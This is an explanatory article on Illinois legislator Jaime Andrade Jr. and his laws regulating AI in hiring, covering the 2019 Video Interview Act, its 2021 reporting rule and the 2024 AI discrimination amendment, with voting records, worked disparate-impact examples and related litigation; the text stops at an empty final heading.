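# Jaime Andrade Jr. and Illinois's early laws on artificial intelligence

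## Who Jaime Andrade is and how he came to legislate on AI

Jaime M. Andrade Jr. is a Democratic member of the Illinois House of Representatives, representing the 40th district, on the northwest side of Chicago. He was chief sponsor of the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019, which requires employers to tell job applicants when AI will assess their recorded interviews. It may have been the first American law of its kind, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, a trade-press article from late 2019. Two more of his bills on AI in employment have since become law. House Bill 53 of 2021 requires some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and House Bill 3773 of 2024 brought AI under the state's civil rights statute. In 2023 he also co-sponsored a colleague's bill creating a state task force on generative AI, the kind that produces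 text and images. He has held his seat since August 2013 and will leave it in January 2027 after losing the Democratic primary in March 2026.

### From the City Council to the House

Andrade came up through Chicago ward politics. He worked for Richard Mell, an alderman (a member of the City Council), from 1998 to 2013, according to BallotReady's candidate profile, *Jaime M. Andrade Jr*. For most of that time he was also a legislative aide at the council, and for the last two years an assistant sergeant-at-arms. When Mell retired, his daughter Deborah gave up her seat in the Illinois House to replace him on the council. The ward committeemen, local party officials who still included Mell, chose Andrade over two other candidates to fill her House seat, according to the Daily Herald's *Former Mell aide selected for legislative seat*. Andrade said at the time that his priorities would be education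 and housing.

Ballotpedia's *Jaime Andrade* lists no technology committee among his assignments at the start of 2015. By the start of 2017 he was chairing the House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics and IT Committee, which he created, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Jaime M. Andrade, Jr. (D)*, his official biography. It is a standing committee, a permanent panel that hears bills in one area of law. He still chaired it in the 2019–2020 term, when he wrote his first AI bills.

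In January 2021 a new Speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, made him one of seven assistant majority leaders, as the Illinois House Democrats announced in *Welch Announces Appointments to House Democratic Leadership Team* (2021). He held that post until 2023, according to Vote Smart. Another member, Edgar González Jr., has since taken over the cybersecurity committee, though Andrade chairs its subcommittee on AI, along with two others on data privacy and social media. In January 2026 he also became vice chair of the Labor and Commerce Committee, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Andrade Assumes Vice Chair Position in Labor Commerce Committee* (2026). The House had sent four of his AI bills to that committee.

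### The class at DePaul

While serving in the Illinois House, which he entered in 2013, Andrade finished a bachelor's degree in accountancy at DePaul University in Chicago in 2014 and then a master's in audit and advisory services, which BallotReady dates to 2021.

Andrade's first AI bill grew out of his master's degree. According to TechTarget, a graduate class on data analytics was discussing AI in hiring, and the students learned that automated hiring decisions could be based partly on facial expressions. Andrade hadn't known this, so he talked it over with a professor, did some research of his own, and concluded that "people should have a right to know this is happening." TechTarget gives no date for the class, but Vote Smart lists him as starting the degree in 2015 and he filed the bill in February 2019, so the class took place between those dates. He may well have been chairing the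 legislature's cybersecurity committee when he first heard of the practice, which suggests that it had drawn little attention.

Andrade's training as an auditor could explain why he chose disclosure first, though that is a guess. He described the aim as "simple transparency". He did not want to prohibit AI in hiring, and thought it would take more research to understand its effects.

On 14 February 2019, the day after he filed the video interview bill, Andrade filed a second bill, HB 2991, which addressed discrimination. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2991 101st General Assembly*, it would have barred predictive software used in hiring or lending from drawing on information that correlates with an applicant's race or zip code. Such information is called a proxy because it can stand in for a trait such as race. The video interview bill, which dealt with disclosure,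 became law within six months, but the idea behind HB 2991 did not become law until 2024.

### How an automated video interview worked in 2019

An automated video interview has no interviewer. The applicant answers recorded or written questions in front of a camera and software scores the recording. TechTarget's description of the products on sale in 2019 gives the main steps:

1. The employer picks a role to fill and settles the questions in advance, so that every applicant answers the same ones.
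2. The applicant records the answers on video.
3. Software converts the recording into measurements, which engineers call features. In 2019 these came from the applicant's choice of words, tone of voice and "microexpressions", facial movements that last a fraction of a second.
4. A statistical model combines the features. The vendor and the employer have trained it beforehand for that particular role, using the attributes of people who already do the job well.
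5. The result decides who goes further. An employer with thousands of applicants can cut the pool to those whom the software rates most likely to succeed, and recruiters spend their time on those.

Step 4 does most of the work. The vendors kept their models secret, but the simplest model of this type is a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where each $x$ is a feature (how often the applicant smiles, say, or how fast they talk), each $w$ is the weight on that feature, and $s$ is the score. Training means choosing the weights so that the company's high performers come out with high scores. Nobody has to decide that smiling matters. If the best flight attendants on file smile a lot, the weight on smiling goes up. Commercial systems were probably more elaborate than this, but any model fitted to existing high performers has the same dependence on who those people are.

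Andrade told TechTarget that people in some cultures normally smile little or avoid another person's gaze, and he wondered whether applicants who grew up in them would now lose any chance of a customer service job. Suppose two applicants give the same answers word for word, but one smiles less because they grew up somewhere that treats a steady smile at strangers as odd. If the formula gives smiling a positive weight, that applicant scores lower. This can happen even though the software has no record of anyone's ethnicity, because smiling acts as a proxy for it. An applicant whose disability affects speech or facial movement could lose points in the same way.

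Bias can also enter through the choice of training examples, where it is probably harder to spot. "High performer" means someone the company hired, kept and rated well. If its managers have mostly hired one sort of person, most of the examples will be that sort of person, and the model will give higher scores to applicants who share their mannerisms, whether or not these matter to the job. A rejected applicant would have no way of knowing this had happened. As Andrade put it, "No one except HireVue knows what they're looking for or how it's done." HireVue, a company in South Jordan, Utah, was one of the main vendors.

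### The vendors' case

HireVue and its customers argued that their software could reduce bias. Human interviewers have prejudices that are hard to measure, they said, whereas an employer can test a scoring system on thousands of applicants and adjust it. Jennifer Carpenter, who ran recruitment at Delta Air Lines, made a similar argument at an industry conference in autumn 2019. Delta had used HireVue's platform to hire flight attendants, and Carpenter said her team checked the software's recommendations for adverse impact and had seen "remarkable improvement" in equal access to the jobs. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told TechTarget that the company had "pioneered" a way of testing for adverse impact and that its system went beyond what the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, expects. He also supported Andrade's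 law.

Adverse impact, or disparate impact, means that a practice has an unequal effect on different groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The agency's usual rule of thumb compares the groups' pass rates. If 50 of 100 white applicants pass a screening and 35 of 100 Black applicants do, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. A ratio below four-fifths (0.8) counts as a warning sign.

This is a real test, and a company that runs it regularly does more than many human interviewers do. Still, neither Parker nor Carpenter gave figures in TechTarget's account, and both had an interest in the answer. The test also works only for groups that the employer tracks. Comparing Black, white, Asian and Hispanic applicants could easily miss Andrade's example, because habits of eye contact differ widely within each group. Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a professor of labor relations and law at Cornell University, wanted the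 law to make employers keep their hiring data for independent auditors to examine. That seems the right response to the vendors, since outsiders should be able to check the software if it is as measurable as they say.

### How a bill becomes law in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly has a House of 118 members and a Senate of 59, and a bill can start in either. The member who files a bill is normally its chief sponsor and steers it through the chamber. Colleagues can sign on as co-sponsors to show support, which commits them to little else. The state constitution, as published by FindLaw, requires three readings on different days in each chamber and a majority of all members elected, not just those present. That is 60 votes in the House and 30 in the Senate, according to the League of Women Voters of Illinois' *How Laws Get Passed in Illinois*.

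HB 2557, which became the Video Interview Act, is a good worked example because it passed with few problems. The dates and votes come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557 101st General Assembly*.

Andrade filed the bill on 13 February 2019. The House Rules Committee, which decides where bills go next, sent it to the Labor and Commerce Committee, which recommended it 25 to 0 on 6 March. The bill had its second reading, when members can propose amendments on the floor, on 19 March. The House passed it at third reading on 27 March, with 101 in favor, 3 against and 4 voting "present", which is a way of abstaining.

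The bill then went through the same steps in the Senate, where Senator Iris Martinez sponsored it. The Senate's Labor Committee approved it 15 to 0. On 23 May the full Senate adopted an amendment that loosened several of the employers' duties, and passed the amended bill 58 to 0. Because the two chambers had passed different texts, the bill returned to the House for a concurrence vote on whether to accept the Senate's changes. The House accepted them on 29 May, 115 to 0. If the House had refused and the Senate had not backed down, a conference committee would have had to look for a compromise, according to the flowchart in the Illinois Legislative Research Unit's *How A Bill Becomes Law in Illinois* (2016).

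After that, the legislature has 30 days to send the bill to the governor, who has 60 days to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, it becomes law. HB 2557 went to Governor J.B. Pritzker on the 29th day, and he signed it on 9 August. HB 53 needed no concurrence vote because the Senate passed the House's text unchanged, 43 to 11, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53 102nd General Assembly*.

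Andrade's first attempt, HB 2991, went to a subcommittee in March 2019, returned to the Rules Committee three weeks later, and lapsed when that General Assembly's two-year term ended. He tried again with HB 1811, which the House passed 104 to 0 in March 2022. It then sat in the Senate's Committee on Assignments, the counterpart of House Rules, until it lapsed in January 2023, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 1811 102nd General Assembly*. His third attempt, HB 3773, passed in 2024 in a much altered form, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773 103rd General Assembly*.

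### Andrade's AI measures

Andrade had a smaller part in the task force bill, HB 3563, than in the others. His office's May 2024 press release, *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, presents it as joint work with Representative Abdelnasser Rashid. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3563 103rd General Assembly* lists Rashid as chief sponsor and Andrade as one of eleven co-sponsors. Andrade joined six days after Rashid filed the bill. More recently, Andrade has introduced a bill on the energy and water use of AI data centers, according to the Illinois House Democrats' biography page, *Rep. Jaime Andrade*. The table covers his bills on hiring and the task force.

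| Year filed | Bill | Subject | Andrade's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | HB 2557 | AI analysis of video interviews | Chief sponsor | Law, in force since 1 January 2020 |
| 2019 | HB 2991 | Race and zip code in predictive tools for hiring and credit | Chief sponsor | Died in committee |
| 2021 | HB 53 | Reporting of applicants' race and ethnicity | Chief sponsor | Law, in force since 1 January 2022 |
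| 2021 | HB 1811 | Second attempt at HB 2991 | Chief sponsor | Passed the House in 2022, died in the Senate |
| 2023 | HB 3563 | State task force on generative AI | Co-sponsor (chief sponsor: Rashid) | Law, in force since 4 August 2023 |
| 2023 | HB 3773 | Discrimination through AI in employment | Chief sponsor | Signed 9 August 2024, in force since 1 January 2026 |

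## The 2019 Video Interview Act and its 2021 reporting rule

The Video Interview Act covers employers who ask applicants for jobs in Illinois to record video interviews and who then use AI to analyze the recordings. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019), has four sections, one of which just gives the title. It differs in several places from the version Andrade filed, also cited as *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019).

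| Employer's duty | Bill as filed, February 2019 | Law as enacted, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the interview | In writing, that AI may analyze facial expressions and consider the applicant's fitness for the job | In any form, that AI may analyze the video interview and consider the applicant's fitness for the job |
| Explanation before the interview | An information sheet on how the AI works and which characteristics it uses | Information in any form on how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it uses |
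| Consent before the interview | In writing | In any form |
| Limit on sharing videos | Only with people whose expertise the evaluation requires | Only with people whose expertise or technology the evaluation requires |
| Deletion | Automatic, within 30 days of the end of hiring | Within 30 days of a request from the applicant |

Both versions bar an employer from using AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented. Under the final law, an employer who receives a deletion request must also tell everyone who has a copy of the video to delete it, including backups, and those recipients must comply. The employer does not have to tell applicants that they can request deletion.

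All these changes came from one Senate floor amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2557* (2019) summarizes. By dropping the written notice requirement, the amendment brought the bill into line with how Andrade had described it to the House in March. He said then that he did not want to "create paperwork" and agreed with a colleague that notice could be verbal, although the text before members still required it in writing.

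Businesses prompted the change to the deletion rule. Tyler Diers, a lobbyist for the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, told TechTarget that members had contacted the chamber after the House passed the bill. He said that deleting every video after 30 days would leave employers no chance "to use this interview internally to make the software better", and that some applicants might want to stay on file so they could apply again.

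The second reason is weak, because the bill could have let applicants choose to stay on file. The chamber may have gained less than it hoped on the first. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Alston & Bird commented that the limit on sharing might indirectly stop vendors from training their software on applicants' videos, because training isn't needed to evaluate the applicant. Employers could therefore keep the recordings but might not be allowed to give them to the software's maker.

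One change broadened the Act beyond its original notice, which concerned only facial expressions, though the products of 2019 also scored tone of voice and choice of words. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis and would rely on speech and language, so the original wording would have fitted its products for barely a year. The Act may have contributed to HireVue's decision, but the company also faced other pressure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and psychologists were publishing doubts about whether anyone can read emotions from a face.

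### The House debate of 27 March 2019

The Illinois House's *Transcription Debate* (2019) records Andrade telling members about a hotel, which he didn't name, that had received 48,000 applications. He said software had rejected 28,000 of them based on a three-minute video. He also said the result had "nothing to do with the answers", which was an overstatement if the software also scored word choice. Two members, Mark Batinick and Keith Wheeler, mainly wanted to confirm that the bill only required notice, and Andrade said it did.

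Mary Flowers, a Chicago Democrat, raised a more basic objection. Andrade had explained that vendors build their models from an employer's best employees, and Flowers asked who those people were. If they included no African Americans or Hispanics, she said, it was clear who would get the job and who wouldn't. "You're giving them a way out," she said, fearing that employers who gave notice and obtained consent could answer any complaint by saying that they had complied with the law.

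Andrade replied, "They are doing it now." He said that nothing in the bill legalized the practice or permitted racial discrimination, and that he was taking "baby steps". He pointed to HB 2991, his bill on proxies for race, which he said was waiting for a bigger ethics package. Flowers called the bill "a giant step forward" for the companies and said she would not contribute to "racist artificial intelligence".

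Andrade was right about the text of the Act, which has no clause excusing an employer from discrimination law. But Flowers had foreseen a real problem, because HireVue later argued in court that the Act shielded it from a stricter privacy statute. She also saw that notice does little for applicants the software rejects, because they still can't tell whether the AI scored their interviews fairly.

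Another member, Ann Williams, asked whether the bill restricted the use of the 500,000 data points that Andrade said the software collected. He answered that it only required notice, then added in closing that it also limited sharing. The sharing limit and the duty to delete both apply to "applicant videos". Read literally, the Act lets an employer keep or share the measurements and scores that software has taken from a video, even after deleting the video.

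The House passed the bill that day with 3 votes against and 4 "present". Some accounts, such as Fisher Phillips' *New Privacy Protections Introduced in Illinois* (2019), say the legislature passed the Act unanimously, but only the Senate vote and the House's concurrence vote in May were unanimous. By then, an amendment had reduced the bill's requirements for employers without addressing the point Flowers had raised.

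### The 2021 reporting rule

Andrade's next AI law, HB 53, partly addressed her concern with a reporting rule meant to produce evidence of racial bias. According to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021), it passed the House 112 to 5 on the consent calendar, a list of bills that leaders expect to be uncontroversial. It met more opposition in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee approved it 6 to 3 before it passed 43 to 11 on the floor.

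The rule, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047*, applies to an employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to decide whether an applicant gets an in-person interview. It works on a yearly cycle:

1. The employer records the race and ethnicity of the applicants who got an in-person interview, of those who didn't, and of those it hired.
2. By 31 December it sends the figures for the 12 months to 30 November to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (DCEO).
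3. By 1 July DCEO reports to the governor and the General Assembly on whether the data disclose "a racial bias in the use of artificial intelligence".

Suppose a hotel chain receives 1,000 recorded interviews, 600 from white applicants and 400 from Black applicants. It automatically invites everyone who scores above 70 to an in-person interview, including 300 white applicants and 120 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below the four-fifths mark. The chain must report its figures, and DCEO could then report the disparity to the legislature.

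If a recruiter opens the list of scores every Friday, looks it over and approves the invitations, the same 420 people get interviews. But the chain no longer relies solely on AI, in the ordinary sense of the word, so it has nothing to report. A regulator might argue that such a cursory approval doesn't count as human judgment, but the rule doesn't define "solely" and would give that argument little support. An employer might also avoid reporting by weighing a written test alongside the video score, or by holding the next round over a video call instead of in person.

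The rule is harder to apply when software rejects some applicants and recruiters choose among the rest. In Andrade's hotel example, software rejected 28,000 applicants and left 20,000. If recruiters then chose whom to meet from those 20,000, software alone would have rejected the 28,000, but nobody would have got an interview without a recruiter's decision. The hotel could plausibly say that the rule did not cover it.

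### Three years of empty returns

In its first report, a short letter, the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) said that no employer had sent any data for the year to 30 November 2022. The department (2024) reported the same result for the following year, as did its *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year to 30 November 2024. The *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) followed in June 2026, but its public catalogue entry gives only the background to the rule.

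*Abstracts of State Reports* (2025), by the research staff of the legislature's Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability, notes the absence of data. The staff logged DCEO's reports of June 2024 and July 2025 on the same day, 16 July 2025. The 2024 report took more than a year to reach them, so probably few people were waiting for it.

Zero reports could mean two quite different things. If $N$ is the number of employers that the rule covers and $c$ is the share of them that comply, the number of reports is

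$$R = N \times c.$$

$R$ is zero if the rule covers nobody, or if it covers 200 employers and all of them ignore it. More years of zeros don't help distinguish these cases, because they measure only $R$, not $N$. To measure $N$, someone would have to survey employers or ask the vendors which customers let the software decide alone. The rule requires DCEO to analyze the data it receives but gives it no power to demand any.

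The rule's narrowness probably explains most of the lack of reports. Employers can avoid reporting by having a recruiter look at the scores, which takes little effort, and a well-advised employer would rather do that than send the state a table of rejections by race. Some non-compliance also seems likely, since Andrade had told the House that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies used the technology, and it would be surprising if all of them had kept a person involved in each decision.

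The rule has produced no public evidence on whether the software is racially biased, because DCEO has had no data to analyze.

### The main criticisms

Lawyers complained early on that the Act doesn't define artificial intelligence. The law firm Alston & Bird thought that the Act seemed to cover software that scores tone of voice, expressions and word choice, might cover software that only makes a transcript, and possibly covered software that cuts the video to its key moments. The Act's wording partly settles the question, because employers must tell applicants that AI may be used to consider their fitness for the job. This suggests that the legislature meant software that judges people, not software that only edits recordings.

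The limits of the word "video" may matter more. The Act covers interviews that applicants record and submit, so it may not cover software that analyzes a live call. A vendor could also argue that a program scoring a transcript is analyzing text, although a court might well reject that argument when the transcript came from the video.

The criticism of the explanation requirement is stronger. An employer must explain how the AI works, but the Act sets no standard for how much to explain. Alston & Bird pointed out that employers may not know the details and even vendors may not know all of them. The firm expected employers to describe what the software does rather than how. A sentence such as "our software uses machine learning to assess your speech and word choice" would arguably comply. The Senate amendment made compliance easier by requiring only "general types" of characteristics. An applicant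 might learn that the software considers facial movement, but not that it gives higher scores for smiling.

The 2019 Act sets no fine and names no agency to enforce it, as Fisher Phillips noted, and the 2021 reporting rule added neither. Willner and Murphy (2022) pointed out in *Class Action Targeting Video Interview Technology Reminds Employers of Testing Risks* that the Act also gives applicants no private right of action, which would let them sue over a breach themselves. Employers may give notice verbally, which makes a breach harder to prove. Andrade told TechTarget in 2019 that he expected later legislation to let people sue if they believed they had suffered discrimination. His HB 3773 of 2024 directly addressed discriminatory effects.

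Ifeoma Ajunwa, the Cornell professor, supported the Act's consent requirement but doubted how much it would achieve. She told TechTarget that consent means less when someone who needs a job gives it to the employer who can provide one. Under the Act, an employer can't use AI on an applicant who refuses, but it doesn't have to offer that person another kind of interview or consider them at all. For many applicants, refusing would mean withdrawing. The Act could have required an alternative, such as having a person watch the recording, so that applicants could refuse AI and still be considered.

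### Suing under a different law

No lawsuit under the Video Interview Act seems to have been reported. Applicants have instead used the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets individuals sue and requires companies to get people's consent before collecting data such as face scans and voiceprints.

In early 2022 six Illinois residents brought a proposed class action against HireVue. Their complaint, *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.*, alleged that the company had captured their facial geometry during interviews, and that facial expressions could make up 29 percent of a candidate's employability score. HireVue replied that it had collected no visual data in nine of the ten interviews in question, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022).

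HireVue also argued that the Video Interview Act covered its product more specifically and therefore precluded claims under the biometric law. In February 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let most of the case, *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.*, go ahead. Judge Jeremy Daniel held that the two laws impose different duties and that complying with one doesn't excuse a company from the other, as Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform* explains. He also rejected the argument that a face scan falls outside the biometric law unless the company uses it to identify someone.

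These rulings decided only whether the case could proceed, and it never went to trial. The judge denied a second motion to dismiss in late 2025. Two months later the three remaining applicants dropped the suit, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported.

The biometric law can't fully make up for the lack of a right to sue under the Video Interview Act. It covers faces and voiceprints, but a program that scores only an applicant's words may collect neither. More applicants may fall outside the law's protection since HireVue stopped analyzing faces.

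### Whether Illinois was first

TechTarget cautiously suggested that the Act was the first of its kind, and later writers have mostly agreed. The claim is correct for hiring. *Current Regulations on AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a law review article, starts its history of state regulation in this area with Illinois.

The claim would not hold for AI laws in general, because California passed its bot disclosure law in September 2018, five months before Andrade filed his bill. The California law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot does not violate the law. Illinois adopted a similar disclosure requirement for job interviews.

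Maryland followed in 2020 with a law that bars employers from using facial recognition in an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The law requires the signature that Illinois had given up, but it does not cover software that scores speech or word choice.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 went further than either state. Employers there can't use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a recent independent bias audit, and they must publish a summary of the results. The final rule followed two drafts and two public hearings, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Unlike Illinois, the city also assigned an agency to enforce the law.

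Even so, that agency seems to have missed many cases of non-compliance. It found one among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Illinois's Video Interview Act doesn't require anyone to carry out such a review.

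## HB 3773: AI and discrimination at work

HB 3773 covers hiring software that rejects more people from one group than from another, a problem that disclosure requirements had not addressed. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general civil rights statute, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Andrade needed three bills and five years to pass it, and the final law works on a different principle from the bill he filed.

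### From banned inputs to banned effects

HB 2991 of 2019 and HB 1811 of 2021 were both attempts to regulate the data that employers and lenders fed into their software. Rep. Jaime Andrade's *Andrade Bill Fighting Racial Bias in Predictive Data Analytics Passes House* explained that predictive tools may draw on the restaurants and neighborhoods people frequent, the websites they visit and the music they like. Many such facts correlate with race. HB 1811 would have put its employment rules in the Equal Pay Act and its credit rules in a consumer fraud statute.

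The original text of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023) moved the employment rules into the Human Rights Act, which has its own enforcement agency. An employer using "predictive data analytics" could not consider an applicant's race, or zip code as a proxy for race, to reject the applicant. Lenders faced a similar ban. Any business that used such analytics to judge the creditworthiness of more than 50 Illinois residents a year would have had 90 days to devise compliance procedures.

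A ban on inputs is easy to get around, even by accident. Suppose 100 people apply from a mostly Black neighborhood (80 Black, 20 white) and 100 from a mostly white one (80 white, 20 Black). Software that rejects everyone from the first neighborhood's zip code passes 20% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones. If the employer replaces the zip code with the length of each applicant's commute, and everyone in the first neighborhood has a longer commute than anyone in the second, the software can still reject the same 100 people. The employer could plausibly have claimed to be obeying the bill.

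The bill stalled in 2023, and in April 2024 the House adopted two amendments from Andrade. One extended the ban to "biographical information, such as race or zip code", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* (2024). Read literally, that wording might have stopped an employer from rejecting someone for lack of experience, since work history is also biographical. The House passed the bill on 19 April, 106 to 0, with one member voting "present".

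Javier Cervantes, a Chicago Democrat, was the bill's chief Senate sponsor. He said in his *Cervantes moves legislation to protect workers from discriminatory use of AI* that he didn't object to predictive models themselves, but to companies using them to single out workers from poorer, Black and Brown communities. The Judiciary Committee approved the House's text 6 to 3. A week later, Cervantes offered an amendment that replaced all of it. On 15 May, the committee backed the amendment 9 to 0 and the full Senate passed the bill 57 to 0.

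| | Bill as filed, February 2023 | Law as enacted, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machine learning that statistically analyzes a person's behavior | AI, including generative AI |
| Ban on employers | Considering race, or zip code as a proxy for race, to reject an applicant | Using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or using zip codes as a proxy for any protected class |
| Notice | None | Employers must tell employees that they use AI for the decisions covered |
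| Consumer credit | Similar ban for lenders | None |
| Diversity | Clause protecting analytics that support the inclusion of diverse candidates | None |

Under the enacted text, replacing zip codes with commute times no longer helps the employer, because the software still passes 20% of one group and 80% of the other.

### The concurrence vote

The amended bill returned to the House on 24 May 2024. Andrade was absent, as was Mary Flowers, who had attacked his first AI bill in 2019. Abdelnasser Rashid presented HB 3773 in Andrade's place, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 100 to 15.

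None of the 15 explained their votes in the debate, which takes up little more than a page of the Illinois House of Representatives transcript. They were probably objecting to the new text, since nobody had voted against the old one five weeks earlier. Only Patrick Windhorst, a Republican, questioned Rashid. He asked "for purposes of legislative intent" whether employers could still use predictive analytics to find applicants within a certain distance of the workplace. Members use that phrase when they want an answer on the record for courts to consult later. Rashid said the bill was not intended to limit this, and that employers could also consider location where it was essential to the job.

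His answer probably protects employers less than it seems to. Courts usually turn to floor statements when a text is unclear, but this text bans AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. A distance limit could have the same effect as the commute times in the example above. A hospital that needs surgeons within 20 minutes of the operating room would have a good case for one, but a company hiring remote bookkeepers would not.

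### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers software that ranks résumés or scores interviews, and a chatbot that a manager asks to compare two candidates. It probably excludes a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as rejecting everyone without a driver's license, because applying the rule doesn't involve inferring how to produce an output.

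The law applies to recruitment, hiring, promotion, renewal of employment, selection for training or apprenticeship, discipline, discharge, tenure, and the terms of employment. It doesn't contain the word "solely", which greatly narrowed the 2021 reporting rule, so an employer can't avoid the law by having a recruiter approve the software's choices.

The law applies to almost every employer in the state. It covers anyone who has at least one employee in Illinois for at least 20 weeks of the year, as well as public bodies and public contractors of any size. Religious organizations are exempt when they hire people of a particular religion for their own activities. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) lists the protected classes, which include race, sex, age, religion, disability, pregnancy and military status.

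The drafting is loose in two places. First, the ban on discriminatory AI and the duty to give notice both refer to "employees", which the Human Rights Act defines to include people who work for pay, apprentices, and applicants for apprenticeships. The definition doesn't mention applicants for ordinary jobs, so an employer could argue that it owes them no notice. That would be odd for a law whose list of decisions starts with recruitment and hiring, and a court could reject the argument because the definition says "includes". Still, the legislature could have prevented the argument by adding "or applicants". Second, the ban on using zip codes as a proxy grammatically applies whether or not the employer uses AI, which works against employers.

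A person who believes an employer has broken the law can take these steps under the Human Rights Act, parts of which appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744*:

1. The person files a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, normally within two years. The department can also file one itself.
2. The department investigates.
3. If it finds substantial evidence of a violation, it files a formal complaint with the Human Rights Commission, a separate body that decides such cases. The person can choose to sue in a state court instead.

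Applicants have no comparable route under the Video Interview Act. The department's power to file its own charges could matter a great deal in cases of AI discrimination, because the evidence of a discriminatory effect lies in all applicants' combined results, and a rejected applicant sees only their own.

### A worked example of disparate impact

Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.5, far below the four-fifths mark. If the tool were equally likely to pass members of both groups, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

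The number of applicants matters as much as the ratio. If the tool advances 6 of 10 from group A and 3 of 10 from group B, the ratio is still 0.5, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. HB 3773 covers employers small enough to have this few applicants, and they will rarely learn much from the ratio.

Even the larger gap doesn't prove that the tool treats similar applicants differently. Suppose the tool advances 70% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% of applicants for office jobs, whichever group they belong to. If 80 people in group A apply for warehouse jobs and 20 for office jobs, 56 + 4 = 60 advance. If the numbers are reversed in group B, 14 + 16 = 30 advance. The whole gap comes from the difference in which jobs the two groups applied for.

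If the gap remains within a single job, the question is whether the tool measures something the job requires. *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (Christlieb, Topic et al., 2026) traces this test to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company hadn't shown that the requirements were closely enough related to job performance. An employer that can show this relationship has a defense under federal law, unless a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose.

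HB 3773 sets no threshold for the ratio and gives employers no such defense. On the strictest reading, an employer breaks the law whenever its AI produces a disparity, even if the software measures exactly the skill the job requires. Courts will more likely interpret "discrimination" in light of the federal cases.

A newer statute makes that reading easier. The Civil Rights Safeguard Act (SB 3777), which Governor Pritzker signed on 31 July 2026, adds disparate impact to the Human Rights Act for all employment criteria from 1 January 2027. It includes a defense that the criteria are job-related, according to LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026). Hiring software would normally count as one of those criteria. An employer with a good justification could therefore win under the 2026 act and still have to argue that the same justification applies under HB 3773.

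### Andrade's press releases and the text

The Illinois House Democrats overstated HB 3773 in two press releases for Andrade. In the May 2024 release, issued after the concurrence vote, they wrote that the bill would stop employers and lenders from considering an applicant's neighborhood, browsing history or taste in music. The law mentions none of these. Zip codes are the only proxy it names, and an employer may use software that considers an applicant's taste in music as long as the results don't discriminate. The release's list closely resembles one in Andrade's release on HB 1811, which gave websites and music as examples of the data such software uses. Someone probably copied the examples and turned them into prohibitions.

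The claim about credit was also wrong, because the Senate had deleted the credit rules nine days earlier. The Illinois House Democrats repeated the mistake in their release after the signing, which Citizen Newspaper Group ran in early September as *Andrade Measure Protecting Consumers from AI-based Discrimination Becomes Law*. Its first sentence said that "families applying for loans or credit" would be better protected, but HB 3773 regulates employers, not lenders. Both releases also described the law as protecting "low-credit individuals", although a poor credit record is not a protected class.

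This may not have been deliberate. The releases fit the older bills fairly well, and whoever wrote them may never have checked the Senate's version. But a reader in Andrade's district who had just been denied a mortgage by a lender's algorithm would have come away believing in a protection that didn't exist.

Illinois later extended disparate-impact liability to lending through the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, sponsored by Senator Adriane Johnson. From January 2027, lenders may not use criteria that have a discriminatory effect on applicants for loans or credit cards unless the criteria are necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest that no other practice could serve, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026).

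### The missing notice rules

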